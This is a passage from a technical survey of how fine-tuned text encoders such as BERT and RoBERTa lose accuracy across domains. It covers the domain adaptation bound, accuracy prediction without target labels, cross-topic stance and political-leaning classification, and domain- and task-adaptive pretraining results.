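Vocabulary overlap is a useful measure of a domain's distance only if unfamiliar words cause the loss of accuracy. Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) tested an extreme case in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*. They replaced every word in a dataset with another word from the same dataset, so that "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". They scrambled the training and test texts in the same way, then fine-tuned BERT on the scrambled data. One version swapped words of similar frequency, and another swapped them at random.

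| Task | Training examples | BERT, normal text | BERT, similar-frequency swap | BERT, random swap | LSTM, normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 159,000 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 550,000 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 108,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
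| Part of speech of each word | 14,000 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Finding names | 12,500 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The LSTM is an older type of network that starts from ready-made word vectors. On all four tasks that label a whole text or a pair of sentences, BERT did better on scrambled text than the LSTM did on normal English. BERT's scores fell more on the two tasks that label individual words, with a 21-point drop in name finding. This makes sense, since a word's identity matters most when the label belongs to that word.

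To check whether BERT had simply learned the new words from the labelled examples, Wu, Liu and Potts trained copies of BERT that started from random weights. On the four whole-text tasks, the pretrained models beat these copies at every depth they tried. On the word-labelling tasks the two were about equal, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing there. They also froze BERT's weights and trained only the classifier on top, and scores fell sharply on three of the four whole-text tasks. Pretraining therefore seems to provide a good starting point that fine-tuning has to adjust. The experiments do not show what that starting point contains.

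Some of the accuracy that remains after the word swap may come from the tasks themselves. Paraphrases often share words, and they still share them after a consistent swap, so a model can compare two sentences without knowing what the words mean. Word overlap doesn't help with the sentiment task, but there the model had 159,000 labelled phrases from which to learn that "engaging" now stands for "worst". The competition's English environmental data had far fewer training cases, 2,059.

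The result also applies only when the labelled examples come from the target text. BERT was both fine-tuned and tested on scrambled text, so pretraining mismatch was extreme but there was no training-set mismatch. When Wu, Liu and Potts trained a simple word-counting classifier on normal English and tested it on scrambled text, its scores collapsed. An encoder can largely overcome unfamiliar vocabulary with enough labels from the new domain, at least when it classifies whole texts. Without those labels, it cannot learn what the new words mean for the task.

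### Predicting the drop without target labels

To predict how a fine-tuned classifier will do on a new domain, the relevant distance is the one between the labelled examples and the target text. The standard theory, which Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2006 and 2010, bounds the error of a classifier h on the target domain:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ · d(source, target) + λ

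The term d measures how much classifiers of the chosen type can disagree on one domain while agreeing on the other. The term λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains, and it is large when labels change meaning between them. Computing λ requires target labels, and d is also hard to estimate, so developers can rarely use such bounds to predict accuracy, according to *ODD* (2025).

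The A-distance is a practical substitute for d. A developer trains a classifier to tell the two domains apart and computes 2(1 − 2ε) from its error ε, which gives 0 for indistinguishable domains and 2 for perfectly separable ones. *PAS* (2026) compares the A-distance with accuracy after adaptation on twelve pairs of image styles, such as clip art and paintings. The correlation was 0.50 for one network and 0.30 for another. A second distance, which compares the domains' average features, had correlations of 0.04 and 0.26. One reason for the weak results is that every A-distance for the first network lay between 1.64 and 1.82, so a classifier could separate any two styles with an error of 4% to 9%. Text probably has the same problem, since BERT's vectors easily separate subtitles from legislation.

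Distances of this kind are also the same in both directions, so they cannot predict a larger transfer drop in one direction than in the other. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, BERT fine-tuned on film reviews scored 0.841 on hotel reviews, against 0.963 for BERT fine-tuned on hotel reviews, a drop of 12 points. On film reviews, BERT fine-tuned on hotel reviews scored 0.730, against 0.913 for BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, a drop of 18 points.

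Recent predictors rely more on the classifier's own behaviour. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested several on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa, using reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. One method, average thresholded confidence, uses held-out labelled examples from the source domain. If the classifier gets 90% of them right, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If only 78% of target texts exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 78%. Another method, difference of confidences, fits a regression that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence.

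For each pair of datasets, Moreo built 100 test samples of 250 reviews, shifting gradually from all source text to all target text. Across the 18 combinations of encoder and dataset pair, both methods' estimates differed from the true accuracy by just under 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that accuracy stays at its source level gave an average error of 5 points. Some of each error is due to chance, since accuracy measured on 250 reviews typically differs by about 1.5 points from an underlying accuracy of 90%.

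Predicting the change in accuracy helps most when the shift is large. When RoBERTa moved from Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes, assuming no change gave an average error of 11.3 points, and the confidence threshold reduced it to 2.6. Since the average sample was half Yelp text, RoBERTa's accuracy must have fallen by around 20 points over the full move. From Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb, assuming no change was off by only 2.5 points, and both predictors did worse, at 4.1 and 5.4. Moreo found that no method could fully compensate as the share of target text rose.

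A developer choosing which domains to label may need only a ranking of them by the classifier's accuracy. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained classifiers on one of 15 domains and tried to rank the others this way. In one dataset the domains were 15 US cities, with tweets labelled for offensive language, and in the other they were 15 categories of Amazon product reviews. Their best method shows a generative model examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers and asks it to predict further mistakes. With Gemma-3-12B as the generative model, the average rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.64 on the tweets and −0.02 on the reviews. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.63 and 0.39.

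The reviews were harder to rank because accuracy varied little between product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 between cities. A "semantic drift" score did much worse on the tweets, with a correlation of 0.04, and reached 0.30 on the reviews. But Rammouz and colleagues computed it from the vectors of the labels, not of the texts, so its poor results are weak evidence against measures such as vocabulary overlap.

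Confidence-based predictors can overestimate a classifier's accuracy on stance. Moreo tested them on pairs of review datasets, where a positive text means much the same thing in both. A classifier trained on reviews could confidently misclassify a post like the earlier one about reactor closures, and the predictor would then predict high accuracy on the posts the classifier gets wrong.

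## What a classifier learns from labelled examples of one domain

Fine-tuning teaches a classifier to use any feature that correlates with the label in its training examples, whether or not that feature is the reason for the label. In a new domain, some of these features are missing and others correlate with the opposite label, so the classifier can be confident and still wrong.

### How a useful cue becomes a misleading one

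Turney pointed out in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) that "unpredictable" can be positive when describing a film's plot but negative when describing a car's steering. A toy classifier with one weight per word can reproduce the error this causes when it is used across domains. All weights start at zero. The classifier adds up the weights of a review's words to get a score s, then estimates the probability that the review is positive as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). After each training review, the program adds (y − p) to the weight of every word in it, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.

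| Training review | Label | p before the update | Weights after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unpredictable plot" | positive | 0.50 | unpredictable 0.50, plot 0.50 |
| "Predictable plot" | negative | 0.62 | unpredictable 0.50, plot −0.12, predictable −0.62 |
| "Unpredictable ending" | positive | 0.62 | unpredictable 0.88, plot −0.12, predictable −0.62, ending 0.38 |

"Plot" occurs in both good and bad film reviews, so a classifier trained on them gives it a weight near zero, while "unpredictable" gets a strongly positive weight. If the classifier is then applied to a car review that says "Unpredictable steering", "steering" has no weight because no film review contained it. The phrase scores 0.88, so the classifier labels the complaint positive with a probability of 0.71.

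A pretrained encoder has an advantage because its vector for "unpredictable" depends on the neighbouring words, and its pretraining text may well have included descriptions of unpredictable steering in accidents. But training on film labels does not encourage it to use that information. A classifier that treats "unpredictable" as always good and one that treats it as good in stories but bad in machines will label every film review identically, so they have the same loss. The pretrained weights, and partly chance, determine which of the two the fine-tuned classifier resembles more.

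Stance adds a further difficulty, because a negative word may describe the problem that the writer wants the target to solve. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grim sentence that argues for gun control by reporting that the death rate rose 63% and the injury rate 156% when mass shooters used high-capacity magazines. A classifier that had learned from reviews that grim words mean disapproval of the subject would wrongly label this sentence "against". Reuver and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on arguments about seven other political topics, and it made the same mistake in nine of ten training runs, so the mistake does not require a sentiment classifier.

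Cues can also reverse between two stance targets. The argument that innocent people will die supports gun control but opposes abortion and the death penalty. *Cross-Target Stance Classification with Self-Attention Networks* (Xu, Paris and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a sentence about stopping the destruction of coral reefs favours the target "climate change is a concern", while a warning that a coal project will damage the Great Barrier Reef opposes the project. If a classifier were trained on the climate target and applied to the coal project, mentions of reef damage would point to the wrong label.

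Classifiers also learn how common each label is. In Xu and colleagues' data, 59.4% of tweets about climate change were in favour and 4.6% against, while 57.4% of tweets about Hillary Clinton were against. A model fine-tuned on the climate tweets is therefore unlikely to answer "against" when the text is unclear.

### The Ben-David bound

The bound from the previous section, target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ · d + λ, can express these failures more exactly. The source error is the share of source texts that the classifier h labels wrongly, and fine-tuning reduces it directly. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines d as twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers of the kind in use, between how often the two disagree on source texts and how often they disagree on target texts, so d runs from 0 to 2. The two treatments of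 "unpredictable" are one such pair, since they agree on every film review and disagree on texts about cars. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can reach.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source texts, and h* is wrong on 4% of source texts and 6% of target texts. Two classifiers can disagree on a text only if at least one of them is wrong, so h and h* disagree on at most 5 + 4 = 9% of source texts. If ½d is 0.12, they disagree on at most 9 + 12 = 21% of target texts. Since h* is wrong on 6% of target texts, h is wrong on at most 21 + 6 = 27%. The formula gives the same figure by adding the source error of h (5), ½d (12) and the joint error (4 + 6 = 10).

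The bound is nearly useless as a numerical forecast. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target domain and other products as sources. With books and DVDs as sources, the distance part of the bound alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. Estimating d from samples also requires a correction for sampling error. With about 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and a linear classifier on 1,600 word features, this correction is roughly 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1.

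The theory was better at ranking source domains. It measures the distance between two domains by how easily a classifier can tell them apart, and sources further from clothing reviews gave higher errors on clothing. The theory also covers training on a mix of source and target labels. For a distance typical of their data, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples should ignore the source labels, however many there are.

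They assumed that λ was negligible for these product reviews. A classifier that gives positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights should work for any product, but for stance detection, one classifier is not guaranteed to work in both domains.

### What a better encoder can and cannot fix

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) calls a good feature representation a crucial factor in adapting a classifier. An encoder that gives restaurant praise and laptop praise similar vectors makes the two domains harder to tell apart, which reduces d. Many methods that adapt a classifier without target labels try to reduce d in this way.

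Reducing d too far can raise λ. For example, if an encoder kept only the tone of each text, negative reviews and negative climate posts would look identical to the classifier. For these texts, d would be zero, but the classifier would have to give them all the same label. If 95% of the reviews were against the thing reviewed and 60% of the posts supported their target (both figures are invented), labelling every text "against" would be wrong for 5% of the reviews and 60% of the posts, while "for" would be wrong for 95% and 40%. The lowest joint error, λ, would be 65%, so the bound would be uninformative even though d is zero.

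A richer encoder would also represent the target of the anger. One classifier could then get both domains right, and λ would fall. But labelled reviews would not teach the classifier to use the target, because angry reviewers are usually angry at the thing they are reviewing. Classifiers that use the target and those that ignore it would agree on reviews and disagree on posts, so d would rise again. Labelling some posts is the obvious way to find out which classifier is right.

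Sometimes the source and target labels conflict, and no encoder can fix that. If the source labels record feeling and the target labels record support, the earlier tweet about climate change as a terror threat has a different correct label under each scheme, so any single answer is wrong under one of them.

### Stance classifiers on unseen topics, 2018 to 2021

Early tests found large losses even between related targets. Xu and colleagues tested how well a network without a pretrained encoder transferred between tweets about feminism and tweets about abortion, and between tweets about Clinton and tweets about Trump. The network scored 61.8 on abortion when trained on abortion tweets and 44.2 when trained on feminism tweets. The transfer drop averages 15.7 points across both directions in both pairs.

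BERT raised the scores, but it still did much worse on some unseen topics than on others. Reuver and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment on 25,492 sentences about eight controversial topics, labelled "pro", "con" or "no argument". They fine-tuned BERT on seven topics and tested it on the eighth, holding out each topic in turn, with ten training runs. The average F1 was 0.617, close to the original 0.613. The scores for single topics ranged from 0.530 on gun control and 0.533 on abortion to 0.660 on nuclear energy and 0.693 on cloning. The number of labels per topic did not explain the differences.

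BERT's performance also varied by class. It recognised sentences with no argument at an F1 of about 0.80 on every topic, but on abortion it labelled 44% of the "pro" sentences as "con" and only 33% correctly. On the minimum wage it labelled 60% of the "pro" and "con" sentences correctly and did not systematically confuse the two. Some topics are probably harder for people as well, since agreement between experts and crowd workers was 0.889 for school uniforms and 0.576 for the death penalty (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

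Reuver and colleagues also trained a classifier that only weighs word counts. It scored 0.517 across topics. Much of BERT's advantage came from marijuana legalisation, where the word-counting classifier scored only 0.323, but BERT still leads by about 7 points without that topic. When trained on about 2,800 sentences about abortion alone, the word-counting classifier scored 0.595, while BERT, trained on about 15,500 sentences from the other seven topics, scored 0.533. The most informative words for abortion included "babies" and "conception" on one side and "reproductive" and "mother" on the other. None of them were among the most informative words for all eight topics together.

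One response is to train on many datasets at once. *Stance Detection Benchmark* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) trained one BERT-large encoder on ten stance datasets, from tweets and debating forums to news and Wikipedia claims, with a separate classifier for each dataset. Joint training raised the average F1 from 0.618 to 0.659, or to 0.670 when the BERT had already been fine-tuned on general language tasks. The smallest dataset, with 935 training examples, gained the most, from 0.535 to 0.721 with joint training alone.

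They then altered the test texts in ways that should leave the stance unchanged.

| Test texts | BERT trained on one dataset at a time | General-task BERT trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Two spelling errors in each input | 0.557 (−9.9%) | 0.577 (−13.9%) |
| "And false is not true" added to each sentence | 0.591 (−4.3%) | 0.587 (−12.3%) |
| Translated into German and back | 0.601 (−2.8%) | 0.638 (−4.7%) |

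The added phrase carries no opinion, yet it erased the gain from joint training. Schiller and colleagues suggest that "not" had become a cue for negative labels, and that a model with more training data had learned such shortcuts more thoroughly. When they reduced the training data to 10%, the gap in robustness between the two models shrank from 3.8 points to 1.5. Part of the loss may come from truncation, because they cut inputs off at 100 word pieces and the added phrase pushed real text out of long ones. Only 63% of the back-translations in their sample kept the original meaning, so that row is less reliable. The jointly trained model still scored higher on two of the three altered sets, and its relative losses are larger partly because it started higher.

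### Political leaning across twelve datasets

Schiller and colleagues tested on the same ten datasets they trained on, so they could not tell whether mixing sources helps on a source the classifier has never seen. Volf and Simko (2025) tested this in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* for a related task, classifying American texts as left, centre or right. Their twelve datasets include news articles, politicians' tweets, party statements, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4.

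In the leave-one-in test, they fine-tuned an encoder on up to 2,000 texts from one dataset and tested it on that dataset and all the others. In the leave-one-out test, they trained on nine datasets and tested on a tenth, after setting aside two that shared articles with another. The table gives average F1 scores. The leave-one-in columns cover the seven datasets with a centre class, for which random guessing would score about 33. POLITICS is a RoBERTa model pretrained further on political news.

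| Encoder | Leave-one-in: same dataset | Leave-one-in: other datasets | Leave-one-out: the nine training datasets | Leave-one-out: left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 | 75.9 | 49.4 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 | 79.7 | 52.1 |
| DeBERTa V3 | 73.5 | 38.9 | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 | 83.2 | 60.8 |

When trained on one dataset, the three general encoders did little better than guessing on the others. This was also true of the five datasets labelled only left or right, where RoBERTa scored 87.2 on data from its training dataset and 51.9 on data from the others, and guessing would score about 50. Training on a mix of nine sources raised the score on unseen data by 12 to 16 points. The mix also had eight or nine times as many labelled examples, so the gain could come from variety, quantity or both.

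The number of examples alone seems to matter less. When Volf and Simko increased the sample to 10,000 texts per dataset and tuned the training settings, POLITICS's score on left-out data rose only from 60.8 to 64.1. The larger version of DeBERTa reached 66.2, but its results ranged from 96.2 on one set of GPT-4 statements to 42.3 on Qbias, a collection of short news items. All these leave-one-out scores are somewhat too high, because Volf and Simko used texts from the left-out dataset to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

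The raw gaps in the table reflect both transfer and the difficulty of the target dataset, but the published scores allow a fairer calculation. RoBERTa trained on the other nine datasets scored 83.4 on those and 38.3 on Qbias, a fall of 45 points. RoBERTa trained on Qbias scored 53.6 there, so the drop due to transfer is 15 points. Over the five datasets that have a centre class and appear in both tests, the transfer drop averages 28 points, to the nearest point, for three of the four encoders and 28.6 for BERT. POLITICS scored 7 points higher than RoBERTa both when the models were trained on the target dataset's labels and when they were not. Its extra pretraining on political news therefore raised its scores but did not reduce the transfer drop.

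A classifier can do well in one domain by learning cues that don't help in others. RoBERTa trained on podcast descriptions scored 99.6 on podcast descriptions and averaged 44.5 on other domains. Each podcast label comes from the known leaning of the show, so a classifier may only need to recognise a show's standard wording. Most of the news labels likewise come from the outlet. Volf and Simko warn that their models may have learned the traits of outlets instead of political leaning, which they did not test. They also cite earlier classifiers that exceeded 90% accuracy on tweets by politicians and other politically vocal users but reached barely 65% on ordinary users.

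The same encoders lost much less accuracy on a related task, deciding whether a text is about politics. In a leave-one-out test over 28 datasets, BERT fell from 97.6 to 93.3 and RoBERTa from 95.9 to 91.0. Words such as "senate" and "election" mark a political text in almost any source, so a single classifier can work across sources and the joint error is small. The features that mark a text as left or right differ far more between a tweet and a news report.

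### Are pretrained encoders already robust?

Encoders are less fragile than results like these can suggest. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT-type models with older networks such as LSTMs on seven datasets and found that the pretrained models usually lost much less performance on new data. The paper reports raw gaps, but its tables contain the scores needed to calculate transfer drops, which are listed here in points. A negative drop means that training on the source domain's labels worked better than training on the target's own.

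| Trained on → tested on | LSTM | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews → short film reviews | 23.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Short film reviews → long film reviews | 11.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| American → Japanese restaurant reviews | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Similarity of headlines → similarity of news sentences | 48.6 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Similarity of news sentences → similarity of headlines | 55.9 | 14.0 | 7.4 |

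The pretrained models were better at detecting unfamiliar input. With the LSTM, a confidence threshold that caught 95% of texts that were not film reviews also wrongly flagged 92% of the real reviews. With RoBERTa, it wrongly flagged 43%, which is still too high for most uses.

However, the domain shifts in the table are mild. Good reviews of Japanese and American restaurants use much the same praise, and the labels mean the same thing. But BERT performed poorly when Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on reviews of baby clothing and tested it on reviews of music.

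Later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) covered more tasks in *GLUE-X*. They fine-tuned models on eight standard language tasks and tested them, without further training, on 15 datasets from other sources. All 19 fine-tuned models in their main comparison lost accuracy, by 20% of their original score on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62, RoBERTa-base from 85.27 to 68.73, and BERT-base from 82.08 to 64.10. People given instructions and a few examples from the original data fell from 87.10 to 80.14, less than half as much as the models. Because people also lost accuracy, some of the models' loss comes from harder test sets. The human scores for three of the eight tasks were provisional.

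Results on individual tasks vary widely around the average. After training on film reviews, ELECTRA-large scored 94.67 on the sentiment of reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart, above the human score of 92.36. On judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, ELECTRA-large scored 37.85 on new data and people scored 58.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An encoder fine-tuned on film reviews can thus be trusted with most other reviews, but this is little evidence of how it will handle arguments over nuclear power.

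Noisy data is a separate problem for pretrained models. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones produced less robust representations than older models when part of the data was noisy.

A classifier that still scores well in a new domain may be relying on different evidence than a human reader would. Yang and colleagues asked people to mark the words that justified each sentiment label in IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews, and compared them with the words whose removal most changed a model's prediction. RoBERTa-large scored 93.07 on sentiment in new sources but had the lowest overlap with the human choices of any model, with an F1 of 11.45 out of 100. The much smaller ELECTRA-small had the highest, at 20.54. The low overlap does not prove that RoBERTa-large uses shortcuts, because removing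 words one at a time is a crude probe and a model can spread its evidence over many words. But it does make high accuracy on four kinds of review weak evidence that a model has learned to judge opinions the way a reader does.

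## Continued pretraining on domain text

Continued pretraining, also called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains a general encoder further on unlabelled text from the target domain. It addresses pretraining mismatch without needing labels, which are usually much harder to collect than unlabelled text. The best-known study reported a gain of 12 points on one task, but in later tests the average gain has mostly been below three points, and some encoders lost accuracy.

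### The procedure

A developer who wants to classify Reddit posts about nuclear energy would first collect unlabelled posts on energy and clean them, which can remove most of the collection. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) gathered 90.8 billion tokens of text such as bug reports and Stack Overflow questions. Removing markup, code and non-English documents left 30.9 billion. They then deleted duplicates and any document that matched their test benchmark, which left 18.5 billion. Removing the benchmark matches is important because an encoder pretrained on the test texts, even without labels, may score higher on them than on new text.

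The developer then loads the general encoder with its original tokenizer and resumes MLM training on the collected posts. In the earlier made-up example, an encoder gave the hidden word "casks" a probability of 0.002, for a loss of 6.2. If further training on energy posts raised the probability to 0.10, the loss would fall to 2.3. Finally, the developer adds a classifier and fine-tunes the model as usual.

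Gururangan and colleagues ran this procedure on RoBERTa for four domains, with 11 to 48 gigabytes of text in each. Training took 12,500 steps of 2,048 sequences on one eight-core TPU, a Google chip for machine learning. Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge*, used much less text, under one gigabyte per domain, and 2,500 steps, and found that more text did not help. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, used much more, training ModernBERT on up to 50 billion further tokens with four H100 graphics processors.

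Continued pretraining can start from a general encoder or from one already trained on text from a related domain. The *CardioLM* models (2026), built for cardiology text in seven European languages, started from a biomedical encoder in languages that had a suitable one, such as Dutch and Italian, and from general encoders in Czech, Swedish and Romanian.

### Task-adaptive pretraining

Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) uses only the text of the task's training set, without the labels. Because this text is short, Gururangan and colleagues trained on it for 100 passes, hiding different words each time. A developer can also combine the two methods by pretraining on domain text, then on the task's text, and then fine-tuning. Gururangan and colleagues put the domain text first because they suspected that a long run on it after TAPT would make the model forget the task's text.

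They compared resource requirements on RCT, the task of identifying each sentence's role in a clinical trial abstract. They kept only 500 labelled examples.

| Further pretraining | Text | Steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.3 |
| TAPT | 80 KB | 200 | 79.8 |
| TAPT plus 50 similar sentences per example | 3 MB | 1,100 | 80.8 |
| TAPT plus 500 similar sentences per example | 24 MB | 9,000 | 81.7 |
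| TAPT on all the text collected for the task | 27 MB | 8,800 | 83.4 |
| DAPT | 47 GB | 12,500 | 82.5 |
| DAPT, then TAPT | 47 GB | 12,600 | 83.0 |

Task-adaptive pretraining took about a sixtieth as many steps as domain-adaptive pretraining and used roughly 1/590,000 as much text, but with 500 texts it gained only half a point. To find more text like the task's, Gururangan and colleagues turned sentences into vectors with a small model based on word counts, then searched a million sentences from biomedical papers for the nearest neighbours of each task sentence. Pretraining on 24 megabytes of such text gave a score within a point of the score from 47 gigabytes.

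The best single source of pretraining text was the rest of the task's own collection, about 180,000 examples with their labels removed. A developer who collects thousands of posts but can afford to label only a few hundred is in the same position, and the unlabelled posts cost nothing extra.

TAPT does not carry over well to other tasks, even within the same domain. When Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the text of RCT and then fine-tuned it on ChemProt, another biomedical task, the model scored 80.4, compared with 81.9 for RoBERTa without adaptation.

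### Results on eight tasks

Gururangan and colleagues tested two classification tasks in each domain. The biomedical tasks were ChemProt, which classifies how a chemical acts on a protein, and RCT, the task described above, here with all its labels. The computer science tasks were ACL-ARC, which classifies why one paper cites another, and SciERC, which classifies how two scientific terms are related. The news tasks were HyperPartisan, which identifies extremely one-sided articles, and AGNews, which classifies articles by topic. The review tasks were Helpfulness, which predicts whether readers found an Amazon review useful, and IMDB, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

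Each score is an average F1 over five training runs. The last column comes from a control experiment in which RoBERTa was further pretrained on text from a different domain.

| Task | Labelled examples | Test examples | RoBERTa | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT, then TAPT | Wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 4,169 | 3,469 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RCT | 18,040 | 30,135 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
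| ACL-ARC | 1,688 | 139 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| SciERC | 3,219 | 974 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HyperPartisan | 515 | 65 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| AGNews | 115,000 | 7,600 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness | 115,251 | 25,000 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| IMDB | 20,000 | 25,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

DAPT raised scores by an average of 4.7 points on the four tasks built on scientific papers, which are very different from RoBERTa's pretraining text, and by 0.9 points on the news and review tasks. TAPT raised scores by about 2 points in both groups, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on the domain being unfamiliar. Using both methods gave the best score on every task except HyperPartisan, where TAPT alone scored 0.4 points higher.

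ACL-ARC has a large effect on the averages. DAPT gained an average of 2.8 points over all eight tasks, but 1.4 without it. TAPT gained 1.6 over the same seven tasks, using a small fraction of the compute.

### The wrong-domain control

Additional pretraining might improve RoBERTa regardless of the text's domain. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues paired each task with a model adapted to a dissimilar domain. They used the model adapted to Amazon reviews for the biomedical tasks, the news model for the computer science tasks, the computer science model for the news tasks, and the biomedical model for the review tasks.

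Continued pretraining on text from the wrong domain lowered five of the eight scores below those of the original encoder and left Helpfulness unchanged. ChemProt fell from 81.9 to 79.4 and HyperPartisan from 86.6 to 76.4.

The two computer science tasks are exceptions. Further pretraining on news raised scores by 3.4 points on ACL-ARC and by 1.9 points on SciERC, more than half of the 3.5 points SciERC gained from computer science papers. Some of the benefit on these tasks may come from extra training of any kind, although the gains from news are similar in size to the variation between runs.

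The control also used domains chosen to be far apart. When Gururangan and colleagues tested the news model on the two tasks from the nearby review domain, it scored 65.5 on Helpfulness and 95.0 on IMDB, about the same as plain RoBERTa, so pretraining on a nearby domain may do little harm.

### Small test sets

The 12.4-point gain on ACL-ARC, the largest in the study, was measured on 139 test examples. The score of a classifier with about 70% accuracy would vary by about 4 points between random samples of that size. Comparing two models on the same examples removes some of this noise, but F1 here is an average over six classes, the rarer of which have only a few examples each. Plain RoBERTa's score also had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the five runs. On the 114 examples of the development set, which researchers use for tuning, DAPT gained only 1.9 points.

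HyperPartisan has 65 test articles, so its 1.6-point gain from DAPT amounts to about one article. On the development set, also 65 articles, DAPT lowered the score from 84.0 to 79.1, and TAPT lowered it to 82.7. Gururangan and colleagues also discarded and reran training runs that failed completely on this task. The 10-point fall in the wrong-domain control comes from the same 65 test articles, but the development score also fell, by 12 points.

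Ke and colleagues saw very high variance on the original test sets, so they moved examples from training to test and repeated the comparison. They also added three tasks in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which judges the feeling a review expresses towards one aspect, such as a phone's sound.

| Task | Labelled examples | Test examples | RoBERTa | DAPT | Gain | Gain in Gururangan and colleagues |
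|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 1,520 | 421 | 66.1 | 68.8 | +2.6 | +12.4 |
| SciERC | 2,260 | 2,388 | 61.0 | 69.0 | +8.0 | +3.5 |
| ChemProt | 2,667 | 7,398 | 72.4 | 72.8 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Restaurant aspects | 3,452 | 1,120 | 79.8 | 80.8 | +1.0 | – |
| Camera aspects | 230 | 626 | 78.8 | 84.4 | +5.6 | – |
| Phone aspects | 239 | 553 | 83.8 | 82.6 | −1.2 | – |

The gain on ACL-ARC shrank from 12.4 points to 2.6, while the gain on SciERC more than doubled. The average gain over the six tasks is 2.8 points. The claim that DAPT helps on average is therefore fairly well supported, but the gain on any one task is hard to predict, even from a published result on the same task. The two studies also used different amounts of text and labels, so test-set size may not explain all of the disagreement.

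### Labels from the target domain

In all of these experiments, the labelled examples and the test examples came from the same dataset and only the encoder changed, so the gains measure pretraining mismatch and not transfer drop. A gain of three points on ChemProt therefore doesn't show how well an encoder adapted to energy posts would classify them after fine-tuning on restaurant reviews. Of the results above, only Volf and Simko's tests on political leaning bear on this question. A RoBERTa with extra pretraining on political news scored higher than the ordinary one, but its score fell just as much when the labelled examples came from other datasets.

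The gain also depends on the number of target labels. DAPT raised the score on RCT by 0.4 points with the full training set and by 3.2 points with 500 labels. With plenty of labels, the encoder learns much of what it needs about the domain during fine-tuning. Continued pretraining is therefore likely to help more in projects that have only a few hundred labels, whose results are also the noisiest.

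### Later tests

The most direct test on opinions about named aspects is in Arabic. In *Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training for Arabic Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Alyami, Jamal and Alhothali (2025) continued pretraining three Arabic encoders on different text before fine-tuning them on hotel reviews. The same-domain text was about 400,000 other hotel reviews, the other-domain text was about 60,000 book reviews, and the text for task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) was about 4,200 texts from the task's own training set. The table gives accuracy on 2,604 test cases, averaged over three runs.

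| Further pretraining | CAMeLBERT-MSA | QARiB | MARBERTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.92 | 86.58 | 87.12 |
| Hotel reviews | 88.26 | 87.17 | 87.39 |
| Book reviews | 87.15 | 84.90 | 86.93 |
| TAPT | 87.29 | 86.33 | 86.75 |
| Hotel reviews, then TAPT | 87.43 | 86.76 | 87.35 |

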